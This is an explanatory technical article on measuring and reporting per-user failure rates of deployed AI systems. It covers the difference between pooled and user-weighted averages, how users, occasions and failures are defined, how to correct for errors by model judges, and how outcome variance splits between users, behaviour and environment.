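# Reporting per-user failure rates of deployed AI systems

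## Why an average failure rate can mislead

A per-user failure rate is the chance that a deployed AI system fails a particular person who uses it. Developers more often publish a single figure for all users, such as the share of test questions a chatbot answers correctly or the share of tasks an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) completes. If that figure is 98%, every user might run into a failure about once in fifty uses, or the system might always fail for one user in fifty and never fail for the rest. Nobody can tell from the average which is the case.

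Engineers who study software reliability, meaning how often programs fail in use, were describing this problem by 1980, and much of the vocabulary below comes from them.

### Terms and formulas

An occasion is one bounded use of the system, such as a task or a conversation, that someone can judge a success or a failure. Let y = 1 if an occasion ends in failure and y = 0 otherwise. Deciding what counts as a failure, and who judges it, takes some care, but for now we assume that everyone agrees. Suppose N people use the system, and user u has n_u occasions, of which k_u end in failure.

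The user-level failure probability is the chance that a given user's next occasion ends in failure, under stated conditions:

p_u = P(y = 1 on the next occasion of user u)

p_u is a forecast, so it differs from k_u / n_u, the share of the user's past occasions that failed. A user with no failures in three occasions could easily have a p_u of 10%.

A conventional program given the same input in the same state either fails every time or never does. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that its failures are still described with probability because nobody knows which inputs will come next, or which untried inputs would expose a fault. Language models add another source of uncertainty, because the same request can produce different outputs.

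The user distribution describes how the values of p_u spread over the population. For any level x between 0 and 1, it gives the share of users whose failure probability is at or below x:

F(x) = (number of users with p_u ≤ x) / N

Two different averages compete for the name "failure rate". The user-weighted average counts each user once:

user-weighted average = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

The pooled failure rate divides all failures by all occasions, so heavy users count for more:

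pooled failure rate = (k_1 + k_2 + … + k_N) / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_N)

The pooled rate needs a denominator, which is often missing. A review of the field, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), notes that records of AI incidents seldom include exposure, meaning how much people used the system. A thousand complaints might come from ten thousand uses or ten million.

### Two systems with the same average

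Two hypothetical systems each have 10,000 users, and every user has 50 occasions. In system A, every user has p_u = 0.02. In system B, 200 users (2% of them) have p_u = 1 and the other 9,800 have p_u = 0. The user-weighted average is 2% for both systems. The pooled rate is also 2%, apart from some chance variation in A, because each system produces about 10,000 failures in 500,000 occasions.

The difference appears when people come back. If a user's occasions are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p_u)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is therefore

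1 − (1 − p_u)^n

A user of system A with 50 occasions has a probability of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, of seeing at least one failure. For a user of system B, that probability is either 0 or 1, however many occasions they have.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one failure after 1 occasion | 2% | 2% |
| After 10 occasions | 18% | 2% |
| After 50 occasions | 64% | 2% |
| After 200 occasions | 98% | 2% |
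| Average failures per affected user after 50 occasions | about 1.6 | 50 |
| Chance that a user who has just met a failure meets another next time | 2% | 100% |

Of system A's 10,000 users, roughly 3,640 would experience no failures in 50 occasions, 3,720 would experience one, 1,860 would experience two, and 780 would experience three or more. System B's users are not spread across a range like this.

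As the top row of the table implies, a tester who gives each of 10,000 people a single try will record about 200 failures from either system, and no analysis of those results can distinguish A from B. The tester would need repeated tries by the same users, or some other knowledge of how users differ.

Which system is worse depends on how much harm a failure does. If a failure means retyping a question, B is worse, because it is useless to 200 people, while A is a mild nuisance to most. If a single failure can wipe out someone's files, A is worse, because it exposes about 6,400 people to that risk and B exposes 200.

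Real systems will usually fall between A and B. If a system fails a tenth of its users on one occasion in five and never fails the rest, the average is again 2%, and about 10% of users meet a failure within 50 occasions. A user's chance of at least one failure in n occasions, 1 − (1 − p)^n, rises steeply at first and then flattens as p grows, so concentrating the same average risk on fewer people always lowers the share of users affected. With an average of 2% and 50 independent occasions per user, that share can be anything from 2% to 64%, and A and B are the two extremes.

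These figures depend on the assumption that failures are independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a traditional measure of software reliability to language models, the probability of failure-free operation over a specified number of future tasks. The paper restricts its method to tasks that each start in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, and warns that long conversations and agents' workflows break the independence assumption. If a system stores a wrong fact about a user and keeps making errors because of it for a week, that user's failures are clustered. The average can then stay at 2% while fewer than 64% of users are affected, each of them more often.

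### What the average is good for

An average failure rate is enough to forecast the total number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates this total by multiplying the expected number of queries by the estimated failure probability. A service that handles a million occasions a month at 2% should plan for about 20,000 failures, whether it resembles A or B. If each failure costs about the same in support time or refunds, multiplying that cost by the number of failures gives the budget. The paper presents its formula as a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries, but the expected total is the same without independence, because expected values add even when events are linked. Dependence affects how far a particular month's total may be from 20,000.

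The weighting matters. That study averaged over 90 prompts, weighting each equally, with 9,000 generated answers per model. Its average can forecast incidents in a live service only if the failure rate on those prompts matches the rate on what users send. The pooled rate is the natural choice for forecasting total failures, because heavy users generate more of the total.

The pooled rate is a poor guide to how users fare, though, and system B shows why. Suppose the 200 unlucky users give up after three failures each. The failures drop from 10,000 to 600, the occasions drop to 490,600, and the pooled rate falls from 2% to about 0.12%. Nothing about the system has improved. The user-weighted average stays at 2% as long as the people who left remain in the count; if the next report covers only active users, it falls to zero. Now suppose instead that the unlucky 200 are the most committed users,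 with 200 occasions each. The pooled rate rises to about 7.5%. In general the gap between the two averages depends on how use and failure go together:

pooled failure rate = user-weighted average + Cov(n_u, p_u) / mean(n_u)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when heavy users have higher failure probabilities and negative when they have lower ones. Failures can also change how people use a system without making them leave altogether. According to course notes at CCSU (Central Connecticut State University), based on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, users learn to avoid features that fail for them, so a program with known faults can still seem reliable. This avoidance also lowers the measured failure rate.

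A similar ambiguity arises across tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. One of their remedies is a consistency score. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, s, and average (2s − 1)² over tasks. An agent that fails every task 2% of the time would score about 0.92, and an agent that always fails the same 2% of tasks would score a perfect 1. The score separates the two agents, but it gives the higher score to the one that resembles system B, even though someone whose work consists of those tasks would see it fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, reasoning that averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely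 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### How one program can fail different users at different rates

Ordinary software often behaves like a milder version of System B. Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, observed that a program with known errors can still serve a user reliably if the user's requests avoid the defective parts. His model combined the reliability of each module with the probabilities of passing from one module to another, which depend on what the user is doing.

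Bosio, Littlewood and colleagues (2002), in *Advantages of open source processes for reliability*, put the point in a simple formula. Let q_iu be the probability that fault i causes a failure for user u on a randomly chosen occasion. Their model treats faults as non-overlapping, meaning that any given input triggers at most one of them, so the probabilities add:

p_u = q_1u + q_2u + q_3u + …

The faults are in the program, but the sizes of the q's depend on the user. A single fault that everyone's work triggers 2% of the time would produce system A, while a single fault in a function that 200 people use every time and nobody else uses would produce system B.

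Bosio and colleagues conclude that vendors and buyers want different numbers. A vendor cares mostly about average reliability across all users, and perhaps about how many are served badly enough to threaten the product's reputation. Buyers care about their own case, and should worry about becoming one of the unfortunate users whom Bosio and colleagues describe as "hidden in statistical averages".

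There are also reasons to expect faults of this kind to last. In the model of Bosio and colleagues, a fault disappears only after a user triggers and reports it and a fix succeeds. Suppose a developer recruits ten random users to try the system 50 times each. They would see about ten failures with system A, but with system B there is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that they would see none, because none of them belongs to the unlucky group. Littlewood and Strigini also remark that many functions in office software are used only by small subsets of users, which makes bugs in those functions hard to find and "economically uninteresting to fix".

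Counting faults does not help much either. In Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. These intervals are also averages, so a customer whose usual work triggered a "5,000-year" fault would encounter it much sooner.

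### Reliability as a property of a system and its users

Xingyu Zhao, a reliability researcher at Wuhan University and the University of Warwick, has applied this tradition to language models in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). Zhao argues that a model has no single reliability, because reliability is a property of a particular version of a service together with specified users and conditions of use. Two people can get different results from the same highly ranked model because they bring different requests. They may also have different requirements, so an answer that one accepts can be a failure for the other.

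Software engineers describe the first of these differences with an operational profile, a quantitative description of how people will use a system. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) proposed it as a guide for deciding where to spend development and testing effort. For a language model, the profile consists mainly of the user's task mix, or how often the user brings each kind of task, from which one can estimate p_u. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate why the profile matters: a model's vendor may want its reliability over everything people do with it, a programmer wants the figure for coding, and a Python developer wants the figure for Python.

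Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing by purpose. Debug testing is meant to find failures so that developers can remove their causes, and it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing assesses whether a system will fail rarely enough in its intended use, so its cases have to represent that use, or the analyst has to reweight them until they do. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test. Benchmarks built from difficult questions are closer to debug testing. Zhao still considers them useful for comparing models and catching regressions, and they can support a claim about reliability when someone shows how their questions relate to what users will ask.

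The general thesis seems hard to dispute, because it assumes only that users differ in what they do and that the system handles some requests better than others. How to measure reliability on this basis is much less settled. Zhao describes the paper as a research agenda and says that nobody has validated the proposed framework as a whole. The empirical studies the paper cites support separate parts of the framework, each in its own setting, and the worked customer-support example uses invented numbers. The paper covers language-model services and leaves to further research a full treatment of agents, whose earlier actions change the conditions for later ones.

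Zhao's "user-specific" is also broader than "per-user" as defined above. Zhao's specified users are often a population, such as the customers of one support service, and a failure probability for that population is still an average. A service with a 2% failure rate across its customers could resemble either system A or system B within that group. Dividing the customers into narrower groups helps, but leaves fewer observations in each. Zhao accepts that for groups with little data, several reliability models may fit equally well, and that the right output may then be a cautious upper bound or a statement that the evidence does not support the claim.

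## Defining the user, the occasion and the failure

Two analysts can report different distributions of per-user failure rates from the same logs if they disagree about who counts as a user, where an occasion ends, or which outcomes are failures. More than one definition is often defensible, but an analyst should choose the definitions before counting, because it is easy to favour those that give more flattering results after seeing them.

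### People, accounts and organisations

We want p_u to describe a person, but logs usually identify something else, such as an account or a browser. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) expect their count of users to be somewhat higher than the number of people. They identify logged-in users by email address, so someone with two accounts is counted twice. They identify logged-out users by browser cookie, so anyone who clears their cookies or uses a second device is counted as a new user.

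Splitting a person this way gives people with several accounts extra weight in the user-weighted average. It also breaks up their history, so one person with ten failures can look like two people with five each.

Merging people is worse, because it hides the users we are looking for. Suppose four members of a household share an account equally, and the system always fails one of them and never fails the others. The log shows one user with a failure rate of 25%, and the person with a rate of 100% does not appear. Likewise, an organisation's overall rate does not show whether its staff fare like the users of system A or those of system B. Treating the organisation as the user makes sense if it bears the loss as a whole, such as when it is deciding whether to renew a contract. Even then, individual identifiers are worth keeping where privacy rules allow, because an analyst can calculate the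 organisation's rate from individual records but not the reverse.

### Messages, conversations, tasks and weeks

For a narrow service such as classifying documents, Zhao suggests that one prompt and its response may be a reasonable unit. Resolving a billing dispute may take several turns, so in Zhao's customer-support example, an occasion is a conversation that begins with a new dispute and ends with an adequate answer, a handover to a human, the customer giving up, or a preset limit on length. The definition must also cover what information the system does not retain between conversations.

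The choice of unit affects which users appear badly served. Suppose every message has an independent 2% chance of an error that ruins the conversation. A user who sends two messages per conversation loses about 4% of conversations, and a user who sends twenty loses about 33%, though both have the same 2% failure rate per message. In practice, a conversation with a bad message can still succeed if the user spots the error early and gets it fixed. A conversation can also fail when every message looks fine by itself, if the work never gets done.

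Tasks probably come closest to what people care about, but their boundaries are hard to draw. Intercom, which sells an AI customer-support agent called Fin, charges for only one resolution per conversation in a billing period, even if Fin resolves several queries. A failure count that also treated each conversation as one unit could miss a query that went wrong if Fin resolved others in the same conversation.

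An occasion can also be a week, which counts as a failure if any use in it fails. This suits work that a single error spoils, but a heavy user's week contains more chances for failure. Weeks without use should be left out of the count, not scored as successes.

### Weighting and Google's user-uptime

After defining the units, the analyst must decide how much weight to give each user. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples of messages from the same group of about 130,000 users. The first represents users in proportion to how many messages they send, which suits a pooled rate. The second takes up to six messages from each user, which comes closer to weighting users equally, but users with fewer than six messages still count less unless the analyst first averages within each user.

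*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) examines the weighting problem in Google's office software, then called G Suite, which included Gmail and Drive. The usual measure there was the success ratio, which is successful requests divided by all requests, or one minus the pooled failure rate. G Suite's most active users were about 1,000 times as active as its least active ones, so they counted about 1,000 times as much. Behaviour also changes during an outage. People give up, which lowers the count of failures, while some programs retry repeatedly, which raises it.

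Their alternative, user-uptime, counts time instead of requests. It treats each request as a probe of whether the system is working for that user, and labels the gap between two consecutive requests from the same user:

- inactive, if the gap is longer than a cutoff
- uptime, if the gap is shorter and the first request succeeded
- downtime, if the gap is shorter and the first request failed

The cutoff is the 99th percentile of the gaps between requests, which for Gmail is 30 minutes. Hauer and colleagues tried multiples of it and found that the results changed little. Without a cutoff, someone who retried until a request succeeded and then went on holiday for two weeks would accumulate two weeks of uptime.

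Suppose a user's requests succeed at 9:00, fail at 9:10 and 9:12, and succeed at 9:20, 9:35 and 11:00. The user has 10 minutes of uptime, 10 of downtime and 15 more of uptime, and the 85-minute gap at the end counts as inactive. Uptime is 25 minutes out of 35, or 71%, and the success ratio is 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the user's software instead retries every ten seconds from 9:10 until the success at 9:20, 60 requests fail and the success ratio drops to 4 out of 64, or 6%, but uptime is still 71%.

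For the whole service, Hauer and colleagues add up the minutes:

user-uptime = sum of uptime(u) over all users / sum of [uptime(u) + downtime(u)] over all users

This distortion occurred in production. In one large user base, 99% of active users generated fewer than 100 events each over the period studied, and the other 1% generated 62% of all events, so the success ratio mostly reflected the experience of that 1%. If, for example, the most active 1% had a failure rate of 5% and everyone else had a rate of 1%, the pooled rate would be about 3.5%, while the user-weighted average would be about 1.04%.

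Retries caused trouble too. One customer with over 100,000 users had a much poorer success ratio than other Gmail users. A few of its users had connected an outside application that could not handle large mailboxes and kept retrying without a pause. The failed requests dragged down the ratio for the whole customer, although only a handful of people were affected and their other requests, such as reading an email, worked. (Google keeps its real availability figures private, so the paper rescales its graphs. They show how the two measures diverge, not the actual levels.)

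User-uptime is still an average over users rather than a distribution, so, like the other averages, it can give the same figure whether everyone loses a little time or a few people lose all of theirs. The formula adds users' minutes together before dividing, so someone active for eight hours counts sixteen times as much as someone active for half an hour, although Hauer and colleagues describe the measure as weighing each user equally.

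Hauer and colleagues detect concentration in time by finding the worst availability in any window of a given length, from a minute up to a month or a quarter. Drive and Hangouts (Google's chat service) had the same rescaled availability over a month, 99.972%, but a single four-hour episode had lowered Hangouts' figure, while Drive had short interruptions throughout. Detecting concentration among users requires keeping a separate figure for each one, such as downtime(u) / [uptime(u) + downtime(u)], and the method already calculates each user's uptime and downtime.

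Minutes are a less natural unit for an AI system's wrong answers than for outages, because a chatbot isn't "down" between a mistake and the next message. The lesson about weighting still applies.

### Refusals, handovers and silent exits

Some occasions are neither clear successes nor clear failures. Suppose 100 support conversations end as follows: 70 with the customer confirming that the answer helped, 4 with a wrong answer, 3 with the system refusing a legitimate request, 8 with a handover to a human, and 15 with the customer leaving without responding. The failure rate is 4% if only wrong answers count as failures and 30% if every outcome except confirmed success does.

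Companies' own definitions can be generous. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer, after Fin's last answer, "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Some of those customers will have got what they needed, but others will have given up. A user who always gives up quietly would have an apparent failure rate of zero. If the 200 unlucky users of system B did this, their failures would not appear in the results. In 2025, a conversation could also count as resolved after a human agent had joined, provided Fin had already answered and the customer had not explicitly asked for more help.

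Whether a handover is a failure depends on what the service promises. A prompt handover is a success if the system's job is to recognise cases it should pass on, but probably not if the service promised the customer an immediate answer.

Each response needs separate labels for whether it is a refusal and whether it is acceptable, because refusing to help with a crime can be the right outcome, while refusing an ordinary request fails the user. In a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) recorded both, as described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Refusals can also be implicit. The Cantonese reviewers found responses that steered the user towards a harmless alternative without saying no, and French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi responses tended to avoid direct rejection, which would seem impolite.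 A rule that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would therefore undercount refusals for speakers of some languages.

It also helps to count refusals separately from wrong answers. Zhao discusses a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often than other models, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. A single correctness score would not show those last two differences.

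For severity, the simplest approach is to store a level for every occasion and calculate a failure probability for each cutoff s:

p_u(s) = P(severity of user u's next occasion is s or higher)

In Zhao's example, failures of severity 3 or higher include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account information, and falsely reporting that a dispute is settled. Because the log records severity rather than only "failed" or "succeeded", anyone who prefers a stricter or looser cutoff can recalculate the failure rate. Averaging the severity scores is riskier, since enough awkward phrases could then outweigh a privacy breach.

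More levels are useful only if judges can tell them apart. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 study of language models as graders, gives some reason to doubt that they can. It found fairly stable agreement on explicit signals such as refusal but weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. Three or four levels, each with written examples, are probably enough for most services.

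### One standard for everyone, or one for each user

The same answer can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models of the time. A fourth model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a specific person, using a profile written by people with professional experience in health or finance. The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for a generic user and 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people. If a score of 3 or below counts as a failure, many answers that pass for a generic user fail for the most vulnerable users.

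Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate their judge against human experts, and they warn that the exact scores depend on its prompt and rating scale. But the gap ran in the same direction for all three models in both subjects, and it did not close when the questions included the details that users said they would disclose.

The main argument against standards that follow each user's needs is that they make failure rates hard to compare. If two users have different standards, someone reading the report can't tell whether a gap between their failure rates comes from the system or from the standards. Individual standards also require information about health, debts or isolation that users may not want to share. And if the standards are based on users' expectations instead of their needs, people who have learned to expect little will appear well served.

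An evaluator can label each occasion twice, once according to a common standard and once according to the user's circumstances. The common standard should cover what is unacceptable for anyone, such as leaking private data or claiming to have finished an unfinished task, and evaluators should use it to compare users. The second label seems worth the extra work in areas like health and money. Evaluators should report who did the rating for both labels because, as Zhao notes, the raters may come from a different population than the users.

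### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an occasion was a failure. Two numbers describe its errors when the verdict is yes or no. Sensitivity is the chance that it flags a real failure, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags a success. If these don't vary with the user, then

observed rate = p_u × sensitivity + (1 − p_u) × false-alarm rate

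With a 2% false-alarm rate, a user who never has a failure has an expected observed failure rate of 2%. This makes system B look much more like system A. If the false alarms are independent, about 64% of B's users who never have a failure would still have at least one recorded over 50 occasions.

Solving the equation for p_u gives a correction that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

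p_u = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For example, if the true failure rate is 2%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate would flag 3.76% of occasions, and the formula converts 3.76% back to 2%. The formula works badly for individuals with few occasions. Someone with no flags in 50 occasions gets an estimate of −2.3%, so the correction is better applied in a model of many users or to a group total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction for accuracy. It treats "correct" as the positive result, so its sensitivity is one minus the false-alarm rate here, and its specificity is the sensitivity here.

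The judge's error rates have to be estimated from occasions that humans have also labelled, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in those estimates in their confidence interval. This uncertainty matters a great deal when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 4 of 200 known successes, its estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%, and judging more conversations by machine will not narrow it.

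For a report on individual users, the larger danger is a judge that is less accurate for some people than for others. Suppose two language groups both have a true failure rate of 2%. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its false-alarm rate is 1% for the first group and 6% for the second, so the observed failure rates are 2.8% and 7.7%. An analyst who corrects both with a single false-alarm rate of 2% gets 0.9% and 6.5%, which widens the false difference between the groups from nearly threefold to sevenfold.

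*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this problem for comparisons between models. The bias from using one set of error rates for both models grows as the gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate shrinks. In a test on biology questions, that gap differed sharply between the two models, and in one case the shared correction gave high confidence that the worse model was better. The same algebra applies to comparisons between two groups of users.

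There is good evidence that model judges vary by language. Vij and colleagues found that a model judge and human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, and on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge passed a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Such errors make a system look safer than it is. The disagreement figures can't be used directly in the formula because they combine missed failures with false alarms. Most languages also had only a few reviewers.

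Language also affects judge models that choose the better of two answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in African ones. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that changing the language flipped 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts, but found no consistent preference for English. Researchers often don't check for such effects. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that they often relied on a single judge model and tended to trust it too much.

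Writing style can have a similar effect within one language. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work showing that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English. A judge that reads the user's messages along with the system's replies could therefore inflate the failure counts of people who write in that dialect.

The remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group in which they might differ. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of responses sorted by the judge's confidence, and an analyst could sort by language instead. When human labels are scarce, the paper's method restricts the error rates to a range that the labels make plausible, which adds some bias but makes the estimates steadier. For a group with no human labels, an analyst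 can only give a range for the true failure rate. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate could be anything from 0 to 5%, an observed failure rate of 5% is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 5.6%.

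## Separating randomness in user behaviour from randomness in the environment

The system can fail on a given occasion because the user left out something important, because a website was down, or because the model happened to produce a bad answer. These causes look the same in a log that records only success or failure, but they need different fixes, and retrying helps with only some of them.

### Four sources of variation

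Whether an occasion fails depends on four things:

- u, the user, with their usual tasks, habits and settings
- b, the user's behaviour this time: what they ask, say and do
- e, the environment: the state of everything outside the user and the model, such as tools, websites and documents
- m, model sampling: the random choices in the model's output when the input and environment are held fixed

Together they determine the outcome:

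y = f(u, b, e, m)

The user affects the outcome directly as well as through b, because the same conversation can be a success for one person and a failure for another. To obtain p_u, we hold the user fixed and average over the other three:

p_u = Σ P(b, e, m | u) × f(u, b, e, m), summed over all b, e and m

The weights P(b, e, m | u) describe how often user u makes each kind of request and encounters each state of the environment. The user distribution then shows only the differences between users' averages.

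Schwartz and Waters (2026) divide the randomness differently in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a white paper for a planned programme of AI trials called FRAME. They separate "user entropy", the variety in how people phrase questions, adapt their work and interpret outputs, from "model stochasticity", the randomness in what a model generates. They argue that the two compound each other, and that user entropy is one of the main things to measure, though most evaluations treat it as noise to remove.

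That argument suits per-user reporting well, but user entropy is too broad a category for this purpose because it combines differences between people with day-to-day changes in one person's behaviour. The share of vague requests is the same whether everyone is vague 22.5% of the time or half the users are vague 5% of the time and the other half 40%, but some users fare much worse than others only in the second case. The two-part division also has no separate category for outages and broken tools.

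The judge is another source of variation in the recorded outcome. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) includes a "scorer" in a similar function, alongside the task, the agent and the environment. The judge can add substantial variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, repeated its whole procedure three times with the model KIMI 2.6 and found a standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points in the success rate. When one fixed set of KIMI runs was judged three times, the standard deviation was 0.79 points. Three repeats give only rough figures, but much of what looked like randomness in the agent may have come from the judge. The examples below assume an accurate judge.

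### Vague requests and outages

Suppose that vague requests always fail, and so does any request during an outage. Outages cover 2% of occasions and strike regardless of what the user is asking. User A is vague 5% of the time and user B 40% of the time. An occasion succeeds only if the request is clear and the service is up, so

p_A = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%

p_B = 1 − 0.60 × 0.98 = 41.2%

If the developer ended all outages, user A would fail on 5% of occasions and user B on 40%. This would remove more than a quarter of user A's failures but only about 3% of user B's. User B's failure rate would fall by only 1.2 points, because 40% of the outages hit requests that would have failed anyway.

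The cause of a failure also determines whether a retry helps. If a user waits for the outage to end and resends the same words, the retry succeeds unless the request was vague. Retrying this way fixes about 28% of user A's failures and 3% of user B's. If model sampling caused the failure, resending the same words immediately may be enough.

Counting each resend as a separate occasion would inflate the failure rate, as with the Gmail retries. If user B resent every failed request once, after any outage had ended, the rate would rise from 41.2% to 57.5%.

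Some environmental faults persist. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) classifies tool faults by whether a retry can fix them. A retry can fix a brief timeout, for example, but not a suspended account. Because a suspended account belongs to one user, it raises only that user's p_u.

### Splitting the variance

How much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between users? Pick a user at random, then one of that user's occasions. For a fixed user, the outcome is 1 with probability p_u and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_u(1 − p_u). The law of total variance says that the overall variance is the average variance within users plus the variance of the averages between users:

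Var(y) = mean of p_u(1 − p_u) + Var(p_u)

To check this, let p̄ be the user-weighted average of p_u. The first term equals p̄ − mean(p_u²), and the second equals mean(p_u²) − p̄². Their sum is p̄(1 − p̄), which is the variance of any yes-or-no outcome with average p̄.

The total variance therefore depends only on the average failure rate, and only its split into within-user and between-user variance shows how users differ. Systems A and B, introduced at the start, both have a 2% average and a total variance of 0.0196, which is all within users for A and all between users for B.

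In a population where half the people are like user A and half like user B, the average failure rate is 24.05%. The total variance is 0.183, of which 0.153 is within users and 0.029 (16%) is between them. The differences between users still matter, since user B fails six times as often as user A. They account for a modest share of the variance because single yes-or-no outcomes are very noisy.

The same law splits each user's own variance further:

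| Share of variance within the user | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (vague or clear) | 71% | 95% |
| Environment (outage or not) | 28% | 3% |
| Interaction between the two | 1% | 2% |

The interaction is there because an outage makes a difference only when the request was clear.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the split between and within groups for tests of AI agents. Their framework concerns tasks, not users. Each task has its own true success probability, the tester runs it several times, and the tasks belong to larger scenarios such as retail or banking support. We can apply the mathematics to users by replacing tasks with users, runs with occasions, and successes with failures. If N randomly chosen users have n occasions each, and everything is independent apart from the shared p_u, the variance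 of the estimated user-weighted average is

Var(p_u) / N + mean of p_u(1 − p_u) / (N × n)

More occasions per user shrink only the second term. With 100 users from the mixed population and 50 occasions each, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. Ten times as many occasions would reduce it only to 1.7. An analyst who treated the 5,000 occasions as 5,000 independent people would report 0.6, which is far too low. Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate the same mistake with 20 simulated tasks and 20 runs of each, where the correct standard error is 7.3 points and the naive one is 2.5.

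Applying the framework to users instead of tasks changes what the "within" variance includes. When a tester repeats a task, the request stays the same, and Milletarì and Kundu attribute the remaining randomness, including any from the environment and the user's replies, to the run. A real user makes different requests on different occasions, so the variance within a user also includes changes in what the person wants and how well they explain it. The framework can separate differences between users from all other variance, but separating user behaviour from outages requires a different kind of test.

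Outcomes on two occasions for the same user are correlated because they share p_u. This correlation, called the intraclass correlation, is Var(p_u) / Var(y). It is 0.16 in the mixed population, and would be 0 for system A and 1 for system B. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate it for tasks, mostly from 64 runs of each question. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search and 0.63 for GPT-5 with web search. They treat a high value as good because it means that repeated runs agree, but when the correlation is calculated for users, a high value means that the same people keep experiencing failures.

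### Repeated runs

The simplest way to isolate model sampling is to send the same request many times, restoring the environment before each run. Any remaining variation must come from the model or the hardware and software that run it.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped a coding agent partway through a task, rebuilt its working environment in a fresh container, and let the same model continue from that point. The models ran at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness by always choosing the most likely next piece of text. One model still departed from its original sequence of actions in 90–96% of trials, and another in about half. The rebuilt environments are unlikely to be the reason, because 99.99% of replayed commands returned the same status code. Gonuguntla attributes the difference to how the two models were compressed and served.

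It isn't obvious whether this kind of randomness belongs to the model or the environment. The distinction doesn't matter to a user, since p_u averages over both. Engineers need a rule, and a workable one is to count as model sampling whatever still varies between identical requests to an identically configured service. Different actions can also lead to the same outcome. None of the 359 continuations with the same model changed whether the task was solved, although the agents solved so few tasks (0–3%) that few successes could have become failures.

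### Replayed inputs

A tester can replay recorded requests to hold user behaviour fixed while changing something else, such as the model or the state of a tool. This works well for requests that need only one answer. For example, User B's vague requests stay vague, and the tester can count how many fail with and without an outage.

Replay does not work when users react to what the system says. They answer a clarifying question, but may argue or give up after a confident wrong answer. In a conversation, b therefore depends partly on m and e. A transcript records how a person responded to one system on one day, and the same person would have responded differently to another system.

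Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, measured how often a model's verdict changes when it receives user messages from another model's conversation. Using simulated users who react to each reply, they found scenarios in which one model passed and another failed. The failing model passed in 45.8% of cases when given the user messages from the passing model's conversation, and the passing model failed in 54.2% of cases when given those from the failing model's. Only 3.6% of verdicts flipped when a model received the messages from its own earlier conversation, so chance explains little of the effect.

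The overall pass rates were much closer, at 35.0% under replay and 36.5% in live conversations. Replay might therefore give a tolerable average while assigning many failures to the wrong conversations, which is a serious fault in a method for measuring individual users. Replay has the same problem with agents' tool use. When Gonuguntla switched models early in a coding task, only 3–8% of the later steps in the old log still matched what happened.

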